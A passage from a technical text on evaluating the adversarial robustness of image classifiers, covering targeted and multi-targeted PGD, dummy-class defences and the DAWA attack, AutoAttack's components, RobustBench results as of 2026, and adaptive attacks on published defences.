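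The attacks were also a weak test of the defence. They were all untargeted gradient attacks on the classifier, made without knowledge of the second network. An attacker who knew about that network could target the wrong class whose parts are most similar to those of the correct class, or alter the image to fool both networks together.

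## Which wrong class the attack aims at

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, but with either the margin loss or cross-entropy it tends to move first towards the wrong class with the highest initial score. That class may be unreachable within the perturbation limit even when a class with a lower initial score is reachable.

### A near rival and a reachable one

Suppose an attacker can change a photograph of a cat in only one direction, by an amount δ between −1 and 1, and a linear classifier computes these logits:

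$$z_{\text{cat}} = 2 \qquad z_{\text{dog}} = 1.5 + 0.25\,\delta \qquad z_{\text{truck}} = 0.8 - 1.5\,\delta$$

| Logit | δ = −1 | δ = −0.4 | δ = 0 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Dog | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Truck | 2.30 | 1.40 | 0.80 | −0.70 |

"Dog" is the closest rival to "cat" in the original photograph, so an attack on the margin loss moves right to raise the dog logit. It ends at δ = 1, where the model still classifies the image as "cat". Moving left would have produced "truck". From a random starting point, small steps lead to "truck" only if the start is left of −0.4, which happens 30% of the time. With two random starts, at least one succeeds 51% of the time. An attack aimed at "truck" moves left from every starting point and always succeeds.

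Cross-entropy does better here. At δ = 0 it weights dog about twice as heavily as truck, but the truck logit changes six times as fast, so the gradient points left. Multiplying every logit by ten makes dog's weight about 1,100 times truck's, and the gradient points right.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) proved that attacking each wrong class separately always finds the best attack on a linear classifier if the set of allowed changes is convex, as it is for a per-pixel limit. In a linear classifier, the difference between two logits is a linear function of the input, so gradient steps can climb it from any starting point. The margin loss takes the maximum of several such functions, which can leave a valley between them, like the one at −0.4.

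They also generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes and ran ordinary PGD on each with two random starts. It succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that had an adversarial example. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but its success rate fell to 92.39% when only one was. A good classifier has few reachable wrong classes, so this weakness of untargeted attacks matters most on the models that are hardest to fool.

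The proof does not cover deep networks in general. Gowal and colleagues constructed cases with non-convex sets where ordinary PGD is the better attack. They still expected the proof's result to carry over to adversarially trained networks, because these are almost linear near an image.

### Where successful attacks end up

Schwinn and colleagues recorded which wrong answers their CIFAR-10 models gave under untargeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, and averaged the counts over the models. The test set has 1,000 images of each class:

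| True class | Misclassified images | Most frequent wrong answer | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 725 | Dog (243) | 34% |
| Dog | 549 | Cat (243) | 44% |
| Car | 225 | Truck (135) | 60% |
| Truck | 295 | Car (126) | 43% |
| Plane | 362 | Ship (162) | 45% |
| Ship | 279 | Plane (105) | 38% |
| Deer | 651 | Frog (200) | 31% |
| Frog | 403 | Deer (160) | 40% |

If the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would receive about 11% of them. Cats and dogs look alike, and so do cars and trucks. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that models confuse planes with ships, and deer with frogs, because the photographs often have similar backgrounds.

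These counts show which wrong classes the attack reached, but it may have been able to reach others. Similar classes may be the easiest to reach, perhaps because they share features. However, an attack that starts by moving towards the nearest wrong class would produce the same pattern even if other classes were also within reach. On the MMA model, the attack using the Jitter loss, which adds noise to vary the target, reached considerably more wrong classes than the DLR attack and left a lower robust accuracy. The narrow range of classes was therefore partly due to the attack, at least on that model.

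ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them nearly alike. Ozbulak, Pintor and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, studied 289,244 adversarial examples that were made on one network and also fooled another. In 71% of cases, the wrong answer was among the five classes that the fooled network had ranked highest for the original photograph. Attacked pictures of dogs and other canines were labeled as another canine 84.6% of the time, although canines make up only 130 of the 1,000 classes. For birds, with 59 classes, the figure was 71.4%.

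Ozbulak and colleagues used ordinary networks, transferred adversarial images and a large perturbation limit of 38/255, so their percentages may not hold for direct attacks on robust models. They also question whether mistaking one brown dog for another should count as a successful attack, though it does under the usual definition of robust accuracy.

In other applications, it matters which wrong answer the model gives. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2023), in *Group-based Robustness*, consider an attacker who wants cars to brake suddenly. Making a 60 km/h sign look like a 50 km/h sign achieves little, but making it look like any of three stop-type signs or a 20 or 30 km/h sign would work. Untargeted robust accuracy gives all these errors equal weight, and an attack aimed at one random sign could miss the dangerous ones.

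### Attacking every class in turn

The multi-targeted attack of Gowal and colleagues replaces the margin loss with a separate loss for each wrong class $t$:

$$L_t(x,y) = z_t - z_y$$

The attack runs PGD at least once for each target class $t$ and counts the image as broken if any run produces a wrong answer. The test is still untargeted, even though each run has a target, because any error counts.

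Running a separate attack toward each wrong class takes more computation as the number of classes grows. At 100 steps per run, it takes 900 steps per image with ten classes, 9,900 with 100 classes and 99,900 with 1,000. Testers therefore usually attack only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leaves out 990 of the 999 on ImageNet.

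This shortcut ranks the classes by their starting scores, the same information that misdirected the untargeted attack. In the three-class example, keeping only the top rival would leave dog and miss truck, while keeping the top two would include truck. The ImageNet evidence suggests that the top few rivals usually include a reachable class, though a defence that changes the order of the logits could make the shortcut less reliable.

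Gowal and colleagues found that targeting a few classes is often enough. With equal computation, attacking only the two highest-scoring wrong classes beat tuned PGD on three of four CIFAR-10 models and all three ImageNet models. The gains on well-known models were modest. With 180,000 steps per image for each attack, the multi-targeted version lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues from 44.51% to 44.05%, and that of the TRADES model from 53.70% to 53.07%.

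On ImageNet, ordinary PGD made a network with denoising layers look more robust than the same kind of network without them, but the two were equally robust under the multi-targeted attack. Both networks were trained against attacks with random targets. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the denoising network had fewer wrong classes that an attack could reach, which would make an untargeted search more likely to miss them.

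Lin and colleagues reduced the computation in another way, using losses that cover a whole set of targets in one run. Attacks with these losses found about as many adversarial examples as separate attacks on each target, and they cut the computation by a factor equal to the number of targets. They took the same time as an attack on one randomly chosen target and succeeded up to 15 times as often.

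The weakness of a single random target explains an apparent disagreement in the literature. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021) notes that some researchers call targeted attacks stronger than untargeted ones and others call them weaker. In its own tests, targeted attacks with one target per image lowered the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST classifier by less than 3 points, while an untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's attack lowered it to below 1%. Pushing an image into one chosen class is harder than pushing it into any wrong class. Targeted attacks are the stronger test only when the tester tries many targets and counts a success on any of them.

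### The same models under both kinds of attack

Croce and Hein compared untargeted Auto-PGD, using the DLR loss and five random starts, with a version that targeted the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. Outside MNIST, the targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models. The exception was the classifier by Xiao and colleagues whose output jumps abruptly. Its robust accuracy was about one percentage point higher under the targeted version.

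The median reduction over the 36 models was about 2.5 points, and a few models lost far more:

| CIFAR-10 model | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Scattering | 48.96% | 37.29% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 49.40% | 37.54% |
| Sense | 48.41% | 35.93% |
| MMA training | 50.26% | 41.74% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| TRADES | 54.04% | 53.10% |

The only other models that lost more than six points were two trained by the Bilateral method. In the tests of imbalanced gradients, all of these methods had also looked much more robust under PGD than they were. Several of them use label smoothing, and fixing the target stops the attack from switching between wrong classes with nearly equal scores. The targeted attack also had nine runs and the untargeted attack only five, but four more random starts would probably not have closed a 12-point gap, given how little 100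 restarts of PGD achieved on the Adversarial Interpolation model.

On MNIST the order reversed, with the targeted attack weaker on six of the nine models, by up to 1.4 points, stronger on two and level on one. Gowal and colleagues saw a similar reversal, with accuracy of 88.21% under ordinary PGD and 88.43% under the multi-targeted attack. They measured how much the gradients varied around each image and found that the larger MNIST models were far from linear there. On such a model, a run can get stuck even when it has the right target, so several starts towards any class may work better than one start towards each. The multi-targeted attack worked better on a smaller MNIST network that behaved more linearly.

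### One run in place of several

A better untargeted search might make most of the separate runs unnecessary. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) switched losses during a single run. Combining cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points, and combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 1.39.

*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, ESANN 2026) develops this idea for Auto-PGD. The simplest version uses cross-entropy to initialise the attack and DLR for the main search. The reverse order was consistently weaker. An improved version, A+, adds a few preliminary steps that use a targeted DLR loss with its sign reversed and the tenth-ranked class as the target. Once the tenth-ranked classes stop changing much from step to step, the attack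 switches to ordinary DLR.

With the sign reversed, the loss rises as the gap between the correct class and the tenth-ranked one grows. The loss divides that gap by the distance from the top logit to the average of the third and fourth, so it can also rise when those two logits move closer to the top. This may be why the steps lead to a better starting point, even though widening the first gap seems an odd way to cause a mistake.

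These are the results for one network design on four datasets, with running times in seconds (SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers):

| Dataset | Untargeted DLR | A+ | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 68.23% (276) | 67.44% (275) | 67.29% (1,938) |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.59% (216) | 38.94% (215) | 38.81% (1,241) |
| SVHN | 66.21% (739) | 64.72% (742) | 64.02% (4,965) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 32.52% (647) | 31.40% (648) | 31.28% (3,294) |

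A+ came within 0.7 points of the targeted attack on all 12 models. With one start, it was five to eight times faster. On four other models, where the untargeted attacks had five starts, it took a little over half as long as the targeted attack.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested conventional, strongly trained models, on which plain untargeted DLR was already within about two points of the targeted attack. They did not report results for models like Feature Scattering, where the gap was 12 points. A+ looks like a good replacement for the ordinary untargeted run, but there is no evidence yet that it can replace separate targeted runs on an unusual defence.

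### Extra classes that absorb attacks

Some defences add a harmless wrong class for untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class, to land on. *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (Lindqvist, 2020) doubled the number of outputs, so that a classifier had two "cat" classes, for example. The classifier was trained on each image once with each label, and it added the two probabilities to get its final answer. An attack that looks for the smallest change to the top output can move an image from one cat class to the other without changing the final answer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Carlini and Wagner's attack was 86.2%, higher than an ordinary classifier's 84.3% with no attack. This result is better explained by the attack stopping too early than by the model being robust.

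Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined extra classes with adversarial training in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*. They had found that an attacked image usually fooled either all or none of four adversarially trained models, and argued that it was too strict to force the hardest images back into their original classes. Their method, DUCAT, gives each class a "dummy" partner. The training target for an ordinary car photograph is 75% car and 25% dummy car, and the target for an attacked one is 100% dummy car. When the trained model predicts a dummy class, the system converts the prediction to the corresponding real class.

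On CIFAR-10, adding DUCAT to ordinary PGD-based adversarial training raised accuracy on unattacked images from 82.92% to 88.81% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%.

The following invented logits illustrate how standard attacks can fail on such a model:

| Image | Car | Dummy car | Truck | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | Car |
| After an untargeted attack | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 | Car |
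| After an attack aimed at "truck" | 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 | Car |
| After an attack on both car outputs | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 | Truck |

The untargeted attack moves the input from "car" to "dummy car", because training has made that the easiest class to reach. By the attack's own criterion, it succeeds when any other logit exceeds the car logit, so a program that stops there ends without searching for a real error. Choosing "truck" as the target does not solve the problem, because the targeted loss raises the truck logit above the car logit but has no term that lowers the dummy-car logit.

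### What the Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack changes

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, changed both the test for success and the loss. With $K$ real classes and the dummy for class $y$ at position $y+K$, the attack succeeds only when

$$\max(z_y,\,z_{y+K}) < \max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i$$

The loss combines two cross-entropy terms, one for the true class and one for its dummy:

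$$L = a\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z,\,y) + (1-a)\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z,\,y+K), \qquad a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y-z_{y+K})}}$$

Here $\tilde z$ stands for the logits divided by the gap between the top two, as in the MIFPE loss. The weight $a$ shifts the attack towards whichever of the two outputs is higher. With $c = 2$, which is close to the best value for one of the models, the car term has a weight of 0.73 on the original car photograph. After the untargeted attack in the table, the dummy term would have a weight of 0.83.

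Yu and colleagues tested models from the DUCAT paper with 100 steps of this attack, and then with a 1,000-step version that also tries individual targets. The second column gives the AutoAttack results that Wang and colleagues reported for the same training methods without dummy classes:

| Dataset and training method | No dummies, AutoAttack | DUCAT, AutoAttack | DUCAT, DAWA | DUCAT, longer DAWA |
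|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-based | 46.74% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency-based | 47.72% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-based | 25.02% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00% | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, consistency-based | 25.39% | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

The dummy classes apparently made all six models less robust than the same training without them. On the first model, DAWA lowered accuracy further in three steps than AutoAttack did in about 4,900. A figure in the same paper gives different values for this model, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the longer DAWA, but the gap is just as clear.

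It is less certain that the attack needs its adaptive weighting. Making the weight switch abruptly between the two terms weakened the attack, but the comparison does not include a simpler loss that treats "car" and "dummy car" as one class by adding their probabilities, which would also penalise both outputs.

Wang and colleagues anticipated that an attacker might try to bypass the dummies, so they tested PGD with one random target per image. Accuracy was 70.23% with real classes as targets and 70.77% with dummy classes, compared with 65.10% under untargeted PGD, and they concluded that targeted attacks were less dangerous. But one random target is a weak test for any model. A more informative comparison is with the model trained without dummies, which scored 73.02% under the same random-target attack. DUCAT scored 13 points higher than that model under untargeted PGD but almost 3 points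 lower under random-target PGD.

They also argued that an attacker with full access knows the network's architecture, weights and gradients but not the rule that converts dummy classes to real ones, which a defender could scramble. But an attacker who can see the outputs could probably identify the pairs from the two highest logits on a few unattacked images, because training puts 25% of the target probability for every ordinary car photograph on the dummy car.

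### Error, correct answer or rejection

Whether a dummy output counts as an error depends on the class the deployed system converts it to. DUCAT converts "dummy car" to "car", so the user gets the right answer for a photograph of a car, and counting that output as an error would underestimate the system's robustness. For the same photograph, "dummy truck" becomes "truck", which is an error, so DAWA counts it as a successful attack.

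A different system could refuse to answer whenever its top output is a dummy class, such as "dummy truck". An attacker who wanted a wrong answer would then have to make a real wrong class the top output. DAWA's figures could overstate the number of wrong answers from such a system, because its test for success does not distinguish "truck" from "dummy truck".

Rejecting an input is safe only if there is a sensible fallback. A bank that sends a doubtful cheque to a clerk loses a few minutes, but a car that cannot read a sign at speed may be in danger. An attacker may also want to cause rejections, for instance to overwhelm the clerks. A single robust accuracy figure does not capture these differences, so an evaluation of a system that rejects inputs should report separate rates for correct answers, wrong answers and rejections under attack, along with the share of unattacked images that the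 system rejects. It should also run separate attacks to cause wrong answers and rejections, since an attack designed for one may be weak at the other.

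## Combining attacks that search in different ways

An attack can fail because of its loss, its target class or the gradients it follows, and a tester rarely knows in advance which of these will cause trouble on a new model. The usual precaution is to run several attacks that search in different ways. The standard set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein put together so that testers would have nothing to tune:

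| Attack | How it searches | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Follows the gradient away from the correct class | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Follows the gradient towards one wrong class at a time | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help | 1 run of 5,000 attempts |

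Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not present it as the strongest possible attack.

### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

Ordinary PGD uses one step size throughout, and the best value differs from model to model. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation limit and shortens it when progress slows. At the starting size, a single step can move a pixel from one edge of its allowed range to the other. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move, which keeps the large early steps from changing direction too abruptly.

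A run of 100 steps has checkpoints after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there.

After halving the step size, Auto-PGD returns to the image with the highest loss so far. Suppose that only 12 of the 19 steps between the first two checkpoints, or 63%, raised the loss. The step size then drops from 16/255 to 8/255, and the search restarts from its best image, which it may have found at step 30. If 15 of the 19 steps had raised the loss and the best value had improved, the search would have continued from its current image with the same step size. The condition on the best loss is there to catch loops, because a run that cycles among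 four points could raise the loss on three of every four steps without improving on its best value.

The checkpoints are fractions of the total number of steps, so a longer run explores for longer before it narrows its search. In Croce and Hein's tests, the loss rose more slowly in longer runs but ended higher. PGD with the same kind of momentum but a fixed step size levelled off at a lower loss for every step size they tried.

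Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. But compared with the fixed-step version that most often did best, it lowered average robust accuracy by only 0.8 points with cross-entropy and 1.9 points with DLR. Switching Auto-PGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average robust accuracy by 5.5 points, so a tester who adopts the new step-size rule but keeps the old loss gets only a small part of the benefit.

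Auto-PGD did worse than fixed steps mainly on models with masked gradients, where the largest fixed step worked best. Large steps probably help there because they depend less on following the loss surface closely.

### Searching for the boundary, and searching without gradients

Auto-PGD looks for the worst image within the limit. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, and the tester then checks whether that change is within the limit. At each step, FAB treats the logits as linear near the current image. The change per pixel needed to reach a particular wrong class is then roughly the gap between the logits of the correct class and that wrong class, divided by the total difference between their gradients. This is the same ratio as in the argument for softer labels.

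FAB moves to the estimated boundary, recalculates the gradients there and repeats, while staying as close as possible to the original image. If the two logits differ by 2 and the gradient differences add up to 100, the estimated distance to the boundary is 2/100 = 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 5/255. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 multiplies both numbers by 1,000, so the estimate doesn't change. FAB also uses the logits directly, which avoids the rounding in softmax that makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. On the overconfident model by Atzmon and colleagues, accuracy was 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 40.73% under FAB.

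FAB still needs gradients that point towards a decision boundary. The classifier by Xiao and colleagues, whose output jumps abruptly as the pixels change, had 79.28% accuracy both under FAB and with no attack, so FAB caused no new errors.

Square Attack uses random search instead of gradients. It picks a random square patch of the image, pushes the pixels in it to the edge of their allowed range, and keeps the change if the model's outputs move closer to a mistake. The patches shrink as the search goes on. Square Attack reduced the accuracy of Xiao's classifier to 20.44%. But random search is inefficient when the gradients are good. The CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues had 53.10% accuracy under Square Attack and 44.28% under Auto-PGD with targeted DLR. For an ImageNet model, the accuracies were 46.8% and 27.7%.

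### Combining the results image by image

Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly and two attacks each break 40 of them. Each attack gives a robust accuracy of 60%. If both attacks break the same 40 images, the combined figure is also 60%. If they break no images in common, only 20 survive both attacks, so the robust accuracy is at most 20%. Averaging the two scores, or reporting the lower one, would give 60% in either case.

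Robust accuracy requires an image to withstand every allowed change, whichever attack finds it. The combined score is therefore

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \prod_{a} s_{a,i}$$

where $s_{a,i}$ is 1 if the model classifies image $i$ correctly under attack $a$ and 0 if it does not. A single zero makes the whole product zero.

For Xiao's classifier, the combined score was 18.50%, compared with 20.44% for Square Attack alone. Since FAB broke none of the images, the two versions of Auto-PGD must have broken 194 of the 10,000 test images that Square Attack missed. On ordinary adversarially trained models, the attacks mostly break the same images. The combined score for the Mądry model was 44.04%, only 0.24 points below the score for targeted DLR alone.

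Croce and colleagues explain that AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence and gives each one only the images that survived the earlier attacks. This saves time but makes the later attacks look weak. In the software guide to RobustBench, Croce and colleagues demonstrate a shortened version on 50 images, of which the model classified 46 correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy broke 19, and Auto-PGD with DLR then broke only one of the remaining 27. DLR might have broken 20 if it had gone first. A tester has to run each attack on every image to compare them.

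Classifiers with random components need a different rule. They may misclassify an image by chance, so if any single mistake counted, an attack's success rate would rise just from making more attempts. Croce and Hein therefore repeated the evaluation five times and used, for each image, the attack that did best on average. They also averaged 20 gradients at every step of Auto-PGD. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make the classifier label the image correctly again.

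### Forty-nine defences tested again

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for eight. An MNIST model with a published score of 64.25% fell to zero. The exception was a model that scored 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in its own paper, which used 180 restarts of a PGD variant with 200 steps each. Some of the published figures came from only part of the test set, so a difference of a point or two may not be due to the attack.

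AutoAttack also gave a lower score than the published one in all nine tests on randomised defences, and the difference was more than 10 points in seven of them.

Every component of AutoAttack did badly on at least one of the 49 models. The table compares each component's worst result with that of the best single attack on the same model, including one by Chan and colleagues and one by Pang and colleagues:

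| Attack | Model with the largest gap | Its score | Best attack's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Xiao | 32.34% | 20.44% | 11.9 |
| FAB | Xiao | 79.28% | 20.44% | 58.8 |
| Square Attack | Chan | 71.43% | 0.53% | 70.9 |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Pang | 89.48% | 0.00% | 89.5 |

Attacks that search in different ways can fail on the same model for different reasons, so variety alone does not make a test reliable. The Chan model kept 58.13% accuracy under FAB and 71.43% under Square Attack. These two attacks have almost nothing in common, and a tester who ran only them might have thought the model fairly robust. Auto-PGD, even with plain cross-entropy loss, reduced its accuracy to 2.06%.

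For two models, a certified lower bound shows that AutoAttack came close to the true robust accuracy. An MNIST model has a certified robust accuracy of 93.32% and scored 93.96% under AutoAttack, so the true figure lies within that 0.64-point range. A CIFAR-10 model listed on RobustBench has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack score of 32.64%. However, both models were trained for certification, which tends to make a network easier to analyse and perhaps easier to attack, so the close agreement is weak evidence about models with masked gradients.

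### The best attack depends on the model and the data

On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest single attack on eight of the nine models and tied for first on the other. It beat targeted DLR by up to 5.6 points. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted DLR was usually the strongest. FAB beat it on the Sense model and on both models trained by the Bilateral method, which had also looked much too robust under PGD. On the six models tested with a limit on the total squared change, the four attacks combined gave the same score as targeted DLR alone.

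Which loss is stronger also depends on the dataset. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 29 leading models from RobustBench. With ordinary PGD, cross-entropy was weaker than DLR on all 18 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models but stronger on eight of the 11 ImageNet models. A tester who dropped cross-entropy because of the CIFAR results would have used the weaker loss on most of the ImageNet models.

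Researchers often test new attacks on just two models, TRADES and the one by Mądry and colleagues. Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may already be overfitted to these models. When they wrote, the best and second-best attacks on the Mądry CIFAR-10 model were only 0.03 points apart, which left little room to show that a new attack was better. A new attack could still be much better or worse than existing ones on an unusual defence.

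### Shorter and longer sequences

Most of AutoAttack's computation makes little difference on conventional models. In the 2020 results, targeted DLR alone came within 0.3 points of the full set of attacks on 19 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255. Five of the other six were Feature Scattering, Adversarial Interpolation, Sense and the two Bilateral models. The largest of these gaps was 4.3 points, and the gap was 13.8 points on Xiao's classifier, which was tested at a nearly identical perturbation limit. Running fewer of the attacks therefore overstates robustness most on models like these, which most need a thorough test.

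Xie and colleagues tried to match AutoAttack with a single new attack, the Probability Margin Attack, or PMA. Its loss is the margin between probabilities instead of logits:

$$L_{\text{PM}} = p_{\max} - p_y$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the highest wrong-class probability. For the cat photograph used in earlier examples, this loss rises from −0.45 to 0.14 when the attack succeeds, and like the margin loss it is positive only for a mistake. Its gradient combines two directions:

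$$\nabla_x L_{\text{PM}} = p_y\,\nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_{\max}\,\nabla_x(\log p_{\max})$$

The first term is the cross-entropy gradient, and the second raises the probability of the leading wrong class. The heavily smoothed model described earlier gives the correct class 19% and each wrong class about 9%. On that model, the probability margin gives the leading wrong logit 11 times the weight of any other wrong logit, whereas cross-entropy weights all nine almost equally.

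PMA also uses the two-stage search from the Margin Decomposition attack. For the first 25 of its 100 steps, it follows only one of the two probabilities, and then it follows the difference between them. It took 3% of AutoAttack's running time, and its scores were at most 0.37 points higher than AutoAttack's on all 29 models. PMA's score was slightly lower than AutoAttack's on two CIFAR-10 models and the same on a third.

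These were all highly ranked, adversarially trained models, which are unlikely to expose a weakness of PMA. When a model is almost certain of the correct class, both terms of PMA's gradient shrink towards zero, as they do for cross-entropy, so PMA would probably fail on the overconfident model by Atzmon and colleagues. By contrast, Croce and colleagues found that most of the adversarially trained models they examined are underconfident.

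Xie and colleagues recommend combining PMA with targeted Auto-PGD. This pair, PMA+, took a quarter of AutoAttack's running time and gave scores 0.02 to 0.15 points lower on all 29 models. Part of the time saved comes from leaving out Square Attack. The omission makes no visible difference on these models, but Square Attack was the component that exposed Xiao's classifier. For a new kind of defence, a tester could run PMA+ first and then use some of the time saved for a search without gradients.

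Xie and colleagues also ran a sequence of 17 attacks, much longer than AutoAttack's, on ten CIFAR-10 models. The combined scores were 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than AutoAttack's on nine of the models and 0.99 points lower on the tenth, which mixes the outputs of two networks. All 17 attacks follow gradients, and 11 of them are PGD or Auto-PGD with different losses and no fixed target. The small differences on the nine models are therefore good evidence that a better loss would not lower these scores by much, but weaker evidence about other kinds of attacks.

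### What AutoAttack's components have in common

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks depend on gradients. If a model's gradients are zero or useless, the evaluation relies on one run of Square Attack, whose 5,000 random attempts may not be enough to find a successful attack. Croce and colleagues showed this on Xiao's classifier, where running Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced the score from 18.50% to 7.40%.

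All four attacks also use the model's ordinary output scores to measure progress, and they stop once the model predicts any wrong class. DUCAT's dummy classes defeat that stopping rule. Because AutoAttack's settings are fixed and public, researchers who keep whichever version of a defence scores best under it may gradually and unintentionally select for weaknesses that AutoAttack misses.

AutoAttack prints a warning that the evaluation may be unreliable if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Square Attack uses random search, which should add almost nothing when the gradients are good, so a larger drop suggests gradient masking.

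### RobustBench in 2026

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and treats adaptive attacks as a complement to it. The test requires all four of AutoAttack's attacks, and the organisers run it themselves on submitted models. They exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because these features often make standard attacks fail without actually making the model more robust.

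As of April 2026, the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had 99 entries, none dated after 2024. The top entry, at 73.71%, was a large network trained with 300 million synthetic images. The table lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy under any recorded attack, and ranks the models by the second. If another attack has lowered a model's score, a note names that attack. Another column marks entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

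For most models, the two scores are identical or differ by a few hundredths of a point. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, for example, an attack called MALT lowered two scores by 0.01 and 0.06 points. A few CIFAR-10 entries changed much more:

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known | Attack that lowered the score | Marked as unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, first network | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with altered gradients | No |
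| MeanSparse, second network | 72.08% | 68.94% | Auto-PGD with altered gradients | No |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Auto-PGD images made on another model | Yes |
| Xiao | 18.50% | 7.40% | 30 runs of Square Attack | Yes |

*MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operation to a network that has already been adversarially trained. The operation suppresses small variations of the network's internal features around their average. This is meant to remove the attacker's changes while leaving ordinary images almost unaffected. Under AutoAttack, it appeared to raise the second network's robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, a record at the time. The later attack replaced the operation's gradient with a smoother approximation, and accuracy fell to 68.94%, about two points below that of the unmodified network.

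The same reversal occurred with the first MeanSparse network, which started at 73.71%, and with Stable Neural ODE, whose underlying model has a best known score of 66.56%. Each defence raised the AutoAttack score but lowered the best known score. MeanSparse would rank first if RobustBench ranked models by AutoAttack alone.

Which result counts as "best known" also depends on which results reach the leaderboard. In April 2026, the leaderboard still listed 68.06% for the mixed model on which the 17 attacks gained almost a point, although Xie and colleagues had reduced the score to 67.07%.

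The warning about Square Attack would have alerted a reader to two of the four large corrections in the table. It did not flag MeanSparse, because one run of random search had not done noticeably better than the misdirected gradient attacks. The MeanSparse errors were found only when someone examined how the defence worked and adapted the attack to it.

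## Attacks designed for a particular defence

If a defence breaks an assumption behind a whole fixed set of attacks, as dummy classes did with AutoAttack's test for success, every evaluation that relies on the set will be wrong in the same way. To build an adaptive attack, the tester instead works out what the particular defence relies on, chooses an objective that reflects it, and removes whatever makes the search for adversarial examples unnecessarily hard.

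### Thirteen published defences

In 2017 almost no new defence came with an adaptive evaluation, and by 2020 nearly all did. To test whether this had made the claims reliable, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, each built on a different idea, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it for the new one.

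Finding the weak point often means examining the parts of a complicated defence separately. One classifier gave each class a score with four terms. Tramèr and colleagues compared the terms and found that only one varied much between classes. Running PGD on that term alone cut the classifier's accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The defence also included a detector for attacked images, but it caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

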